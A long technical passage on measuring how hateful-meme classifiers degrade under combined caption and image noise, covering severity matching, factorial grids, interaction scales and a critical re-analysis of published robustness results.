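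A tester can instead choose settings that leave the noisy version equally similar to the original. For pictures, a common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the two versions in small windows and averages the results:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the window's average brightness in the original and noisy pictures, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of its pixel values in each, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two sets of pixel values. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical pictures score 1.

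SSIM can be low even when a change barely affects a model's accuracy. If a picture is darkened to a tenth of its brightness, the brightness part of the formula, without the constants, is 2 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.2. The part with the variances has the same value, so their product is about 0.04. The constants raise this somewhat, particularly in flat areas, but the score would still indicate that the picture is very different from the original, even though this change only slightly reduced the accuracy of the models in VLM-RobustBench. SSIM also compares pixels at the same position, so a slight shift of the whole picture can lower the score sharply.

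Other measures are designed to follow human perception more closely. Hu and colleagues reject the mean squared difference between pixels because it reflects visible change poorly. Like Shen and colleagues, they use visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Subtracting it from 1 gives a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (everything lost). This measure doesn't work for geometric changes either.

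For text, edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Turning "monday morning face" into "monday mornign face" takes two substitutions in 19 characters, or 11%. But edit distance ignores meaning, as the change from "love" to "hate" in the tumbleweed meme showed.

Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The similarity of vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), so vectors that point the same way score 1. But sentences with opposite meanings often use nearly the same words and can score high, while a misspelling that any reader would understand may score low because the embedding model handles it badly. Ryan and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.2 between each noisy question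 and the original. They tried up to 100 times to reach it and dropped the question if they failed. This threshold is loose, and dropping questions can leave each level with a different set.

None of these measures makes severity comparable between text and images, because an SSIM of 0.9 and a text similarity of 0.9 are on unrelated scales. Similarity is more useful within one channel, for instance to set comparable levels of blur and sensor noise.

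Image and text noise can be compared by how much each reduces human accuracy. The tester finds the amount of blur and the rate of typing errors at which people still label, say, 95% as many memes correctly as they do without noise. The same kind of human check used to test whether a meme's label still holds after noise is added can supply these figures, but it has to cover several strengths of each type of noise, which is expensive.

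In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) collected human judgements of text with visually altered characters and trained models to predict them. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.91 at predicting whether a text was legible, and picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time. Such a model could help automate setting severity levels for look-alike characters, but typing errors and paraphrases would need their own data.

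Human recognition is also an imprecise measure of mild noise. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, people's accuracy fell slowly as noise increased, then much faster beyond a turning point. Recognition therefore barely differs between many mild noise strengths, and a small human check isn't enough to distinguish them. Severity levels can be matched more precisely beyond the turning point, but the labels become doubtful there.

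The fourth rule is equal frequency. The tester measures blur and typing errors in a sample of real posts, then picks equally common strengths of each, such as the levels that one post in ten reaches or exceeds. This is the best rule for estimating how much performance a classifier loses in everyday use. However, it needs a representative sample of uploads, which outsiders rarely have, and the results go out of date as phones, websites and habits change. Equally common levels of noise also may not be equally hard to handle. If real blur is usually severe and real typing errors are usually slight, a frequency-matched test should show a larger loss from blur even in a classifier that handles both equally well.

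### How the matching rule can reverse the result

In this invented example, a tester runs one classifier under four levels of blur and four levels of typing errors. Similarity is SSIM for images and, for text, 1 minus the ratio of edit distance to caption length. Recognition is people's accuracy on the noisy memes divided by their accuracy on clean ones. Frequency is the share of real posts with at least that much noise, and loss is the classifier's drop in macro-F1, in points.

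| Noise | Similarity | Recognition | Frequency | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, level 1 | 0.95 | 99% | 20% | 1 |
| Blur, level 2 | 0.88 | 98% | 10% | 3 |
| Blur, level 3 | 0.75 | 95% | 5% | 6 |
| Blur, level 4 | 0.60 | 85% | 1% | 12 |
| Typing errors, level 1 | 0.98 | 98% | 10% | 2 |
| Typing errors, level 2 | 0.95 | 95% | 3% | 4 |
| Typing errors, level 3 | 0.90 | 88% | 1% | 9 |
| Typing errors, level 4 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.1% | 15 |

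The tester can now match the channels in four ways:

| Matching rule | Loss from blur | Loss from typing errors | Weaker channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at level 3 | 6 | 9 | Words |
| Both at a similarity of 0.95 | 1 | 4 | Words |
| Both at 95% recognition | 6 | 4 | Picture |
| Both reached by 10% of posts | 3 | 2 | Picture |

Only the rule for pairing the levels differs between rows; the classifier and the noise stay the same. A claim that a classifier is weaker in one channel is therefore incomplete unless it states the matching rule. Human recognition is the most defensible rule for claims about the classifier's own abilities, because the classifier is then expected to handle whatever noise people can handle. Frequency is a better rule for claims about losses on a particular platform.

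### Strength-response curves

A tester can publish the whole strength-response curve for each noise family instead of relying on one matched pair of levels. The curve plots the score against the strength of the noise, so readers can apply a different matching rule and see whether the score falls steadily or drops sharply at some point.

A few preset severity levels can miss much of the possible range. Shen and colleagues found that the five levels of ImageNet-C cover between 33% and 59% of the range from no visible change to total loss for the nine corruptions they examined. For Gaussian noise, almost all the test pictures fell in the upper half of the range. This affected how models ranked: a model called SIN scored higher than a related model, SIN_IN_IN, on ImageNet-C but lower over the full range.

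The accuracy curves of two models can also cross. Under another type of random noise, the larger of two versions of a model called DeiT was more accurate than the smaller one up to a visible change of about 0.8, and far less accurate beyond that. In a test at a single strength, either version would have looked more accurate, depending on the strength chosen.

Shen and colleagues summarise a curve in one number by taking the area under it, which is the average score over the full range of visible change. They first fit a smooth curve that can only fall as noise increases. This removes random bumps, but it would also remove a real reversal like the one for glass blur, so the tester should also plot the measured averages.

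For a meme test, five strengths per noise family plus the clean baseline are a reasonable start, with extra points wherever the score drops suddenly. Plotting the score drops from text and image noise against human recognition makes them directly comparable. If typing errors lower the score more than blur does at every level of recognition, the classifier handles typing errors worse by that standard. If the curves cross, the tester should report the recognition level where they do.

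With transcript input, a blank picture and an empty caption are useful end points because they show how much performance the classifier loses without each channel. In VLM-RobustBench, removing the picture lowered scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Low-severity glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, so it removed a much larger share of the picture's contribution on MMMU-Pro. The paper calls this share the relative corruption error.

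### Random seeds and repeated draws

Most noise is random, so the same setting can damage a meme in many ways. One typing error may fall on "the" or on the insulting word. Fixing the random seed makes the noise reproducible, so every classifier receives the same noisy memes. Saxena and colleagues calculated a separate seed for each question from its position in the list, so every model received the same noise but no two pictures shared a random pattern. A seed based on each meme's permanent identifier is safer, because removing one meme from the list then doesn't change the noise in the others.

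A fixed seed doesn't show how much the result depends on that seed. Suppose a classifier always gets 700 of 1,000 noisy memes right and 100 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right, depending on where the errors fall. The expected accuracy is 80%, and the standard deviation between draws is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5)/1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. Two runs with different seeds would typically differ by about a point, which is enough to create or hide a small difference between neighbouring levels. Averaging five draws per meme reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 points. Changes with no randomness, such as JPEG compression at a fixed quality, need only one run.

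Using the same random draws at every severity level makes the curve smoother. For typing errors, the tester gives each letter of a caption a random number between 0 and 1 once per draw, then damages every letter whose number is below the chosen rate. The letters damaged at 5% are then also damaged at 10%, along with some new ones. If the score rises with severity, the cause therefore can't be that the errors moved to less important words.

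## Crossing text and image noise in a full grid

A classifier that handles typing errors and blur each on its own may still fail on a meme that has both. Testing text and image noise separately can't reveal this, so the tester also has to combine them. The standard method is a factorial design, which pairs every text condition with every image condition.

A condition is one noise family at one severity. With T text conditions and I image conditions, plus a "no noise" option for each channel, the full grid has (T + 1)(I + 1) cells. One is the clean baseline, T + I have noise in only one channel, and T × I combine noise in both. For example, three text families and four image families at two severities each give T = 6 and I = 8, so the grid has 7 × 9 = 63 cells, 48 of them combined. Testing the channels separately would take only 15 cells, but only the combined cells show how a classifier performs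 when both channels are noisy. Smaller designs are available for testers with little computing time.

A full grid also improves the estimate of each kind of noise's effect. The difference between the average scores in the typing-error and clean-caption rows measures the effect of typing errors across pictures of varying quality, not just perfect ones.

### Calculating an interaction

Let A(t,i) be the classifier's score with text condition t and image condition i, where 0 means no noise. The drop in a cell is

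D(t,i) = A(0,0) − A(t,i)

and the interaction is the part of the combined drop that the two single-channel drops don't account for:

Interaction = D(t,i) − D(t,0) − D(0,i)

In an invented example, a classifier catches 80% of hateful memes when they are clean, 76% with typing errors and 77% with blur. If the drops of 4 and 3 points add up, the classifier will catch 73% of the memes with both.

| Caught with both | Combined drop | Interaction | Meaning |
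|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | +3 | The combination does more damage than the sum of its parts |
| 73% | 7 | 0 | The damages add up |
| 75% | 5 | −2 | The combination does less damage than the sum of its parts |

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different comparison in *Modality Fault Lines*. They tested 14 models on 273 questions that come with text, pictures or video, and sound, and compared each combined cell with the worst of its single-channel cells. In the example, the worst single-channel score is 76%, so all three outcomes would count as worse than either kind of noise alone, even the one with a negative interaction. The comparison is useful, but it can't show whether the damage is additive.

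An average can also hide what happens to individual memes. If each meme scores 1 when the classifier labels it correctly and 0 otherwise, every meme has its own interaction, and the average of these interactions is the interaction in accuracy. The table shows three patterns among memes that the classifier labels correctly when they are clean.

| Typing errors only | Blur only | Both | The meme's interaction |
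|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |

If 40 memes follow the pattern in the top row and another 40 follow the pattern in the bottom row, the interaction is zero. But 40 of these memes fail only when text and image noise are combined, and no single-channel test could have found them. The number of memes that fail only in combination is therefore worth reporting alongside the interaction.

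### The choice of scale

"No interaction" can mean that each kind of noise subtracts a fixed number of percentage points from the score, removes a fixed share of the score, or divides the odds by a fixed factor. The odds are the probability of catching a meme divided by the probability of missing it. Taking a logarithm turns division into subtraction, so under the third definition each kind of noise subtracts a fixed amount on the log-odds scale.

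The three scales can lead to different conclusions about the same results. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful memes when they are clean, 40% with heavy text noise, 40% with heavy image noise and 15% with both.

| Scale | Effect of each kind of noise | Expected with both | Observed 15% means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Subtracts 40 points | 0% | Less damage than expected |
| Ratios | Halves the score | 20% | More damage than expected |
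| Log-odds | Divides the odds by 6 | 10% | Less damage than expected |

In the last row, 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 40% to odds of 2/3, which is a sixth as large. Dividing 4 by 6 twice gives odds of 1/9, or 10%.

Points are the natural scale for a platform because they translate directly into numbers of missed memes. Some evidence suggests that log-odds are closer to how models combine text and pictures. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four open models 2,765 questions in which a written passage supported one answer and a picture supported another. They crossed six levels of blur with six levels of random word replacement and measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the picture's answer in all 36 cells.

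Their formula starts with the model's preference when it has no evidence, then adds the evidence from the passage and the picture, each multiplied by a fixed weight. They fitted the weights on the 11 cells with noise in at most one channel, then predicted the 25 combined cells for new questions. The predictions explained between 80% and 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. Adding an interaction term changed these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points. A rule that followed the more confident channel explained only 45% to 61%.

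Even when evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, text and image noise can have a positive or negative interaction in percentage points. Suppose each kind of noise lowers the log-odds that a classifier flags a hateful meme by 2. A meme that starts at log-odds of 3 has a 95% chance of being flagged, which falls to 73% with either kind of noise and 27% with both. Each kind alone causes a 22-point drop and both together cause a 68-point drop, so the interaction, which is the combined drop minus the sum of the separate drops, is +24 points. A meme that starts at 1 has a 73% chance, which falls to 27% with either kind and 5% with both. The separate drops are now 46 points each and the combined drop is still 68, so the interaction is −24 points. The noise changes the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, and the sign differs only because the classifier was more confident about the first meme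 to begin with.

Barua and colleagues studied conflicts between two sources, and nobody has shown that hateful-content classifiers follow the same formula. Their result is still a reason to check for an interaction on the log-odds scale before attributing it to a special weakness in the classifier.

Some interactions appear on every scale. If blur lowers the score for clean captions but raises it for misspelt ones, that reversal remains on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. For other interactions, publishing the four scores behind each one lets readers recalculate it on the scale they prefer.

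### Where interactions come from

The type of meme matters as much as the classifier. Let a be the probability that the classifier can still recover the caption's part of the message after text noise, and b the same probability for the picture after image noise. Assume the two are independent, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.8.

| Where the hate is | Caught with text noise | Caught with image noise | Caught with both | Interaction |
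|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the combination, so the classifier needs both channels | 70% | 80% | 56% | −6 |
| In each channel separately, so either is enough | 100% | 100% | 94% | +6 |
| In the caption alone | 70% | 100% | 70% | 0 |

In general, the interaction is −(1 − a)(1 − b) if the classifier needs both channels and +(1 − a)(1 − b) if either is enough. A dataset's average interaction therefore depends on how many memes of each kind it contains. Memes whose hate comes from combining text and image, such as 141 of the 490 that Van and Wu sorted, would tend to give lower interactions than memes that repeat the insult in both channels.

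A positive interaction arises when one channel can compensate for damage to the other. The classifier can use a sharp picture to interpret a garbled caption, but not once the picture is blurred too. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) provides some support for this mechanism. It damaged either the text or the image in steps of 10% and estimated how much each contributed to the decisions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. As one channel deteriorated, the estimated influence of the intact one grew. But the tasks involved pictures of digits and medical images, and estimates of influence don't prove that the model used one channel to compensate for the other.

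A negative interaction arises when text noise has already made a necessary caption useless, so blur can do little further damage. It also arises when the score reaches its floor. A classifier with 75% accuracy on a balanced test set can lose only about 25 points before it does no better than guessing. If text noise and image noise each lower accuracy by 15 points, the combined drop can hardly be 30, so the interaction will be about −5 or lower. A tester should mark such cells, because their interactions result mostly from the floor.

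Noise can also mislead a classifier, as well as deprive it of information. When Kang and colleagues applied heavy visual noise, all 14 models were less accurate with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. The models may have relied on text that was readable but wrong and ignored text that was obviously garbled, though Kang and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't identify the mechanism. Testing only one text severity would not have revealed this reversal.

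Another reason to include mild noise in the combined cells is that combinations may cause failures at strengths that look safe in single-channel tests. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, used an automated search to find changes that stop models from locating objects in photographs. In almost every comparison, changing both the picture and the prompt succeeded about as often as changing the prompt alone. But in 12 of 16 comparisons, the successful joint changes altered the prompt significantly less. These results can't be used to estimate an interaction, because the joint search used different prompt changes from the text-only search.

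### Four kinds of caption noise by three kinds of image noise

Tong and colleagues ran the fullest published grid for hateful memes. They trained classifiers on 3,136 memes from PrideMM, set aside 924 for validation and tested on 1,003, and they added noise only to the test memes. Shah and colleagues' MemeCLIP trains small modules added to CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. MemeBLIP2 does much the same with BLIP-2, but BLIP-2's text and image encoders do not start out matched to each other, so the added modules also have to connect them.

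Tong and colleagues also built a version of MemeBLIP2 with a text-denoising adapter. The text encoder turns a caption into a list of numbers, x, and the adapter replaces it with

y = x + s · g · MLP(LayerNorm(x))

MLP is a small neural network that calculates a correction from a standardised copy of x. The gate g, between 0 and 1, depends on the caption and sets how much of the correction to apply. The learned parameter s sets the overall strength. If g is 0, the caption's numbers don't change. The adapter was trained only on clean memes, so its training data contained none of the noise it was supposed to remove.

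The next table combines MemeCLIP's results into one grid. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Captions | Clean pictures | Fixed optimised pattern | Common corruptions | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.4 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| Typing errors | 72.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 70.8 | 72.6 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Trigger phrases | 72.5 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| Back-translation | 74.3 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

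These are the results for MemeBLIP2 without the adapter:

| Captions | Clean pictures | Fixed optimised pattern | Common corruptions | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.7 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| Typing errors | 72.4 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 72.4 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Trigger phrases | 74.1 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| Back-translation | 71.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

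The clean-picture column comes from a separate text experiment, in which MemeCLIP's clean accuracy was 74.3% and MemeBLIP2's was 76.8%. GPT-4.1 was included only in the single-channel tests. Results for the version with the adapter cover only the clean baseline (73.0%) and the twelve combined cells (68.8% to 73.0%).

Tong and colleagues conclude that text is the weaker channel and that MemeCLIP is more robust than MemeBLIP2. Across the cells that combine text and image noise, MemeCLIP lost an average of 2.9 points of accuracy and MemeBLIP2 lost 3.7. With the adapter, MemeBLIP2 lost an average of 2.0 points, which they describe as the most robust result of the three. However, its clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower than without the adapter.

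They attribute MemeCLIP's advantage partly to CLIP's 400 million noisy training examples, compared with 129 million curated images for BLIP-2, and partly to CLIP's "trainable vision stack". But they also describe MemeCLIP as keeping CLIP frozen, which conflicts with the second explanation. They ran no experiment to separate the two explanations.

The paper gives the drop in each combined cell but not the interactions. The following table shows the calculated interactions in percentage points of accuracy, with each drop measured from the clean score in its own experiment. Rounding in the published scores can shift each interaction by up to 0.2 points.

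| Caption noise | MemeCLIP: pattern | MemeCLIP: corruptions | MemeCLIP: AugMix | MemeBLIP2: pattern | MemeBLIP2: corruptions | MemeBLIP2: AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.7 | +3.3 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | −0.8 | −1.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Trigger phrases | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Back-translation | +5.5 | +6.0 | +5.4 | −2.8 | −5.3 | −4.5 |

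Back-translation alone did not lower MemeCLIP's score and common corruptions alone lowered it by 2.0 points, but together they lowered it by 8.0, so the interaction is +6.0. For MemeBLIP2, the same two kinds of noise lowered the score by 4.9 and 1.9 points separately but by only 1.5 together, an interaction of −5.3. Most of the other interactions are small and negative, and with about 1,000 memes, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

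The sign of the interaction also depends on the metric. MemeBLIP2's interactions are negative in ten of the twelve cells for accuracy but positive in all twelve for AUROC, where they range from +1.5 to +5.8 points. Text noise alone lowered its AUROC by at most 0.4 points and image noise alone by at most 1.7, while the combinations lowered it by 2.0 to 7.9. A claim that the two kinds of noise reinforce each other in this model would therefore hold for AUROC but mostly not for accuracy.

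The common-corruptions column is also hard to interpret, because it merges all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at strengths the paper doesn't state. If three of them had an interaction of +10 points with a given text noise and the other twelve had none, the column would show only +2.

### Real interactions or differences between runs

The back-translation results for MemeCLIP suggest that clean images may have compensated for damage to the text. When Tong and colleagues also ran MemeCLIP without the images, back-translation lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points, from 58.9% to 54.8%. Noisy images might not compensate for this damage.

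The rest of the grid doesn't support this explanation. With the pictures switched off, typing errors lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, more than back-translation did. If pictures acted as a back-up, typing errors should also have a large positive interaction with image noise, but their interactions are between −1.0 and +0.1. The fixed pattern and AugMix did MemeCLIP almost no harm on their own, so they are unlikely to have stopped the picture from helping.

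The interactions are also suspiciously similar, at +5.5, +6.0 and +5.4 for three very different kinds of image noise. The reason becomes clearer when the interaction is written in terms of the scores:

Interaction = A(t,0) + A(0,i) − A(0,0) − A(t,i)

Every interaction in a row is calculated from the same text-only score, A(t,0). If that score is 5 points too high, all interactions in the row are 5 points too high. An error in a picture-only score shifts a whole column, and an error in the clean baseline shifts the whole grid. We would therefore expect a nearly constant row if the text-only score came from a different run. If back-translation actually lowered MemeCLIP's score by 5.6 points under the conditions of the combined test, the three interactions would be −0.1, +0.4 and −0.2.

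MemeBLIP2's results are odd in the opposite direction. With back-translated captions, it was 1.7 to 2.3 points more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. If both tests used the same captions, all three kinds of image noise must have helped it, though none did when the captions were clean. Translation software can produce a different paraphrase each time, so the combined test may have used different captions. But that would explain both anomalies only if the new captions were harder for MemeCLIP and easier for MemeBLIP2.

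MemeBLIP2's AUROC is stronger evidence that the runs differed. In the text experiment, the model's clean accuracy is higher than in the other two, but its clean AUROC is lower, at 0.808 instead of 0.821. A different threshold could explain the accuracy but not the AUROC, so the scores for the clean memes must have changed, perhaps because the researchers used another trained copy of the model or prepared the inputs differently. Using 75.7% as the clean score everywhere would raise all of MemeBLIP2's interactions by 1.1 points. The interaction for back-translation with common corruptions would then be −4.2 instead of −5.3, and the interaction for typing errors with AugMix would change sign, from −1.0 to +0.1.

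The combined cells may also have used fewer memes. In a test on exactly 500 memes, every accuracy is a multiple of 0.002, so its third decimal is even. The third decimal is even in 35 of the paper's 36 combined accuracies, but in only 8 of the 18 clean and single-channel accuracies for MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2. This is only a hint, because the remaining combined accuracy is 0.689. A smaller test set would affect every row, so it can't by itself explain why back-translation stands out.

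The most likely conclusion is that the large back-translation interactions come mainly from differences between runs. HateProof's one combined condition has a related problem, because nobody knows which single-channel cell to compare it with. A tester can avoid both problems with four precautions:

1. Run every cell with the same trained model, threshold and software version, on the same memes.
2. Generate each noisy caption and each noisy picture once, save them, and reuse the saved files in all cells that need them.
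3. Save the classifier's score for every meme in every cell, so that others can recalculate the results.
4. Run the clean baseline again at the end. If its scores have changed, find out why before calculating any interaction.

Saving the files matters even with a fixed random seed, because a new version of a translation or image program may produce different output. *Which Source Wins?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting text and pictures, meets part of this standard by giving every model the same degraded picture and using the same corrupted text for both of its scoring methods. A grid must also use the same misspelt caption with the clean picture, the blurred picture and every other version of the picture.

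Quality control can make it hard to use the same memes in every cell. Kang and colleagues had people check the altered pictures and sounds, kept only 80.5% of them, and calculated each cell's accuracy from the questions that remained in it. To avoid comparing different items, a tester can calculate each interaction only from memes that pass the check in all four cells, and report how many there are.

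Repeating the experiment by Tong and colleagues under these rules would take little compute. A grid of 20 cells with 1,003 memes requires 20,060 classifications per model, plus one more clean run.

### A grid of memes that need both channels

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) includes a small grid of graded text and image noise, though it addresses a different problem. Delattre, Wu and colleagues developed a method to guarantee that limited changes to a text and a picture can't alter a classifier's decision. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and bases the decision on all the results. Because the noise itself lowers accuracy, they used the grid to measure the loss.

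Their classifier was LLaVA-Guard, a general safety model that takes the text, the picture and a written policy as separate inputs and outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe". They used an image-editing model to remove the words from pictures in the Hateful Memes dataset, and kept 400 memes that LLaVA-Guard classified as safe given only the text, safe given only the picture, and unsafe given both.

Clean accuracy is 100% by construction because the researchers kept only memes that the model flagged. Each drop in accuracy is therefore the share of memes whose decision changed from unsafe to safe. The grid contains no harmless memes, so it can't show whether noise causes false alarms.

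In the first version of the test, each word or word fragment had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random one. The rows show the strength of the image noise, and the cells show accuracy in percent.

| Image noise | No text noise | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 75.7 | 32.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 91.9 | 74.8 | 33.8 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 | 88.6 | 68.1 | 32.9 | 2.4 |

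Text noise appears far more harmful than image noise, but the comparison is unequal because a denoising program cleaned the images before LLaVA-Guard received them, while nothing repaired the text. Randomly replacing words also changes what a text means, as Delattre and colleagues acknowledge. When half of the words are replaced, "Safe" may well be the correct answer, so that column fails the validity requirement for a perturbation.

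All six interactions in percentage points are negative:

| Image noise | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.1 | −9.5 | −7.1 |
| 1.0 | −3.8 | −11.9 | −10.0 |

In the last column, the combined drop has to be smaller than the sum of the separate drops, because the score can't fall below zero. Replacing half of the words lowered the score by 96.2 points and the milder image noise lowered it by 8.1, which add up to more than 100.

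On the ratio scale, the last column changes sign. The milder image noise left 91.9% of the clean score, so the expected score with both kinds of noise is 91.9% of 3.8%, or 3.5%. The actual score is 2.9%, so the damage is greater than expected. But the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of memes out of 210, so the expected and actual scores are about 7 memes and 6, or about 7 and 5 with the stronger image noise. Neither difference is enough to conclude that the noise compounds. The log-odds scale doesn't help here, because a clean score of 100% has infinite odds.

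The earlier calculation predicts negative interactions for memes that need both channels. Delattre and colleagues confirmed how much these memes depend on the combination in another experiment, where they kept a random half of the text and of the image patches. The average probability of an "Unsafe" answer fell from 1.00 to 0.12. They explain that the chance of preserving every necessary clue shrinks multiplicatively when both channels lose information.

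The second version of the test left the original text intact and put noise only in words added at the end. This is a better example for a meme test because it preserves the message and keeps scores well above their minimum. The percentages correspond to 233 memes. The classifier missed 11 of them with the milder image noise alone, 26 with the strongest text noise alone, and 27 with both. Adding the two separate counts would give 37 misses, and treating the two effects as independent would give about 36.

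The interaction is −10 memes, or −4.3 points, and neither the floor nor a destroyed caption can explain it. The two kinds of noise probably affected mostly the same memes, those on which LLaVA-Guard was already close to answering "Safe". The totals can't confirm this, because image noise might also have corrected some decisions that text noise had changed. Comparing the decisions for each meme across all four cells would show which happened.

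## Measuring the damage in each channel

To compare the damage in the two channels, a tester has to turn the scores in the grid's cells into losses. Researchers do this in several ways, and the method can affect which channel looks weaker.

### Five measures of one loss

In tests by Tong and colleagues, common image corruptions lowered MemeCLIP's accuracy from 74.4% to 72.4%. The model reached 58.9% with the captions alone. In the table, c is the clean score, p is the score under noise and u is the score without the noisy channel, all in percent.

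| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point drop | c − p | 2.0 points |
| Absolute robustness | 1 − (c − p)/100 | 0.980 |
| Relative robustness | 1 − (c − p)/c | 0.973 |
| MultiModal Impact score (MMI) | (c − p)/c | 2.7% |
| Relative corruption error | (c − p)/(c − u) | 12.9% |

Tong and colleagues took their absolute and relative robustness scores from *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, 2022), which tested how well models find the video that matches a written description. A value above 1 on either score means the model did better with noise than without it.

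Absolute robustness is the point drop in another form, and MMI is 1 minus relative robustness, so a report needs only one of each pair. Absolute and relative measures can give different results. A classifier that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 60% to 54% both have a relative robustness of 0.90, but the first loses 9 points and the second 6.

Neither robustness measure corrects for guessing. If noise reduced MemeCLIP to coin-flipping, its accuracy would be about 50% and its relative robustness would still be 0.67. To reach 0, the model would have to get every meme wrong, and no accuracy can produce a negative value. Tong and colleagues are therefore wrong, in the case of accuracy, to write that 0 means a model has lost all discriminative power and that negative values mean it scores below the random baseline.

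A tester can correct for guessing by subtracting the score of a program that always gives the same answer. Shah and colleagues labelled 50.97% of the items in PrideMM as not hateful, so a program that never flags anything would score about 51%. MemeCLIP scores 23.4 points higher than that on clean pictures and 21.4 points higher on corrupted ones. By this measure, the corruptions removed 8.5% of the model's advantage over a constant answer.

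### A unit error in *Rainbow Noise*

The formula for absolute robustness divides by 100 because it is meant for percentages. Tong and colleagues entered accuracies between 0 and 1 without changing the formula. Typing errors lowered MemeCLIP's accuracy from 0.743 to 0.721, a drop of 2.2 points, which should give an absolute robustness of 0.978. The paper reports 0.99978. On this scale, even a classifier whose accuracy fell from 74.4% to zero would score 0.993, so all systems look almost perfectly robust.

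The paper also reports the same three figures for MemeCLIP, MemeBLIP2 and MemeCLIP without captions under the three kinds of image noise: 0.99995, 0.99970 and 0.99980. These can't be right for all three set-ups, because AugMix lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for MemeCLIP and 1.7 for MemeBLIP2, but raised it by 2.4 for MemeCLIP without captions. That increase should have given a value above 1.

The unit error doesn't affect relative robustness because the drop and the clean score are in the same unit. Before publishing absolute robustness scores, a tester can check the code with a 10-point drop, which should give 0.90.

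### Whether text or image noise does more harm

MMI comes from *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, in which Qiu, Zhu and colleagues tested 12 models on five tasks, such as finding the picture that fits a description. They applied 17 kinds of noise to images and 16 to text, one channel at a time, and concluded that image noise does more harm. The table shows the average MMI for one of their search tasks on the Flickr30K photographs. "Tuned" models had extra training for the task.

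| Model | Image noise | Text noise |
|---|---|---|
| ViLT, tuned | 21.7% | 11.8% |
| CLIP, not tuned | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| CLIP, tuned | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| TCL, not tuned | 24.2% | 11.0% |
| TCL, tuned | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| ALBEF, tuned | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| BLIP, tuned | 9.2% | 3.9% |

Untuned CLIP is the exception. It also lost more from text noise on COCO, a second set of photographs (13.4% compared with 11.2%). MemeCLIP is built on CLIP, but its added modules were trained on memes.

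Schiappa and colleagues likewise found that noisy video did more harm than noisy text. Later studies disagree on which kind of noise does more harm. Text noise did more harm in *Rainbow Noise* and in the tests by Chen, Gu and colleagues and by Ryan, Ip and colleagues, but image noise did more harm in HateProof. Unmatched severity levels and different input set-ups probably explain part of the disagreement.

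The effect of noise in each channel also depends on the task. A search system can only guess if either the picture or the description is missing, because it has nothing to match. A meme classifier can often make a fair guess from one channel, and the two may contribute unequally. If it relies mostly on captions, noise that destroys a tenth of the useful information in a channel will lower its score more when applied to the text than to the image.

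### Dividing by what the channel contributes

Relative corruption error corrects for unequal reliance, but Saxena and colleagues defined it only for pictures. A score of 100% means the noise has removed all of the picture's benefit, and a higher score means the model would do better with no picture.

The next table extends the same calculation to text for MemeCLIP. It uses the most harmful kind of noise in each channel, which is common corruptions for images and gradient-chosen edits for captions.

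| | Picture | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both channels | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy without this channel | 58.9% | 48.5% |
| The channel's contribution | 15.5 points | 25.9 points |
| Largest loss from noise | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Loss as a share of the contribution | 12.9% | 13.5% |

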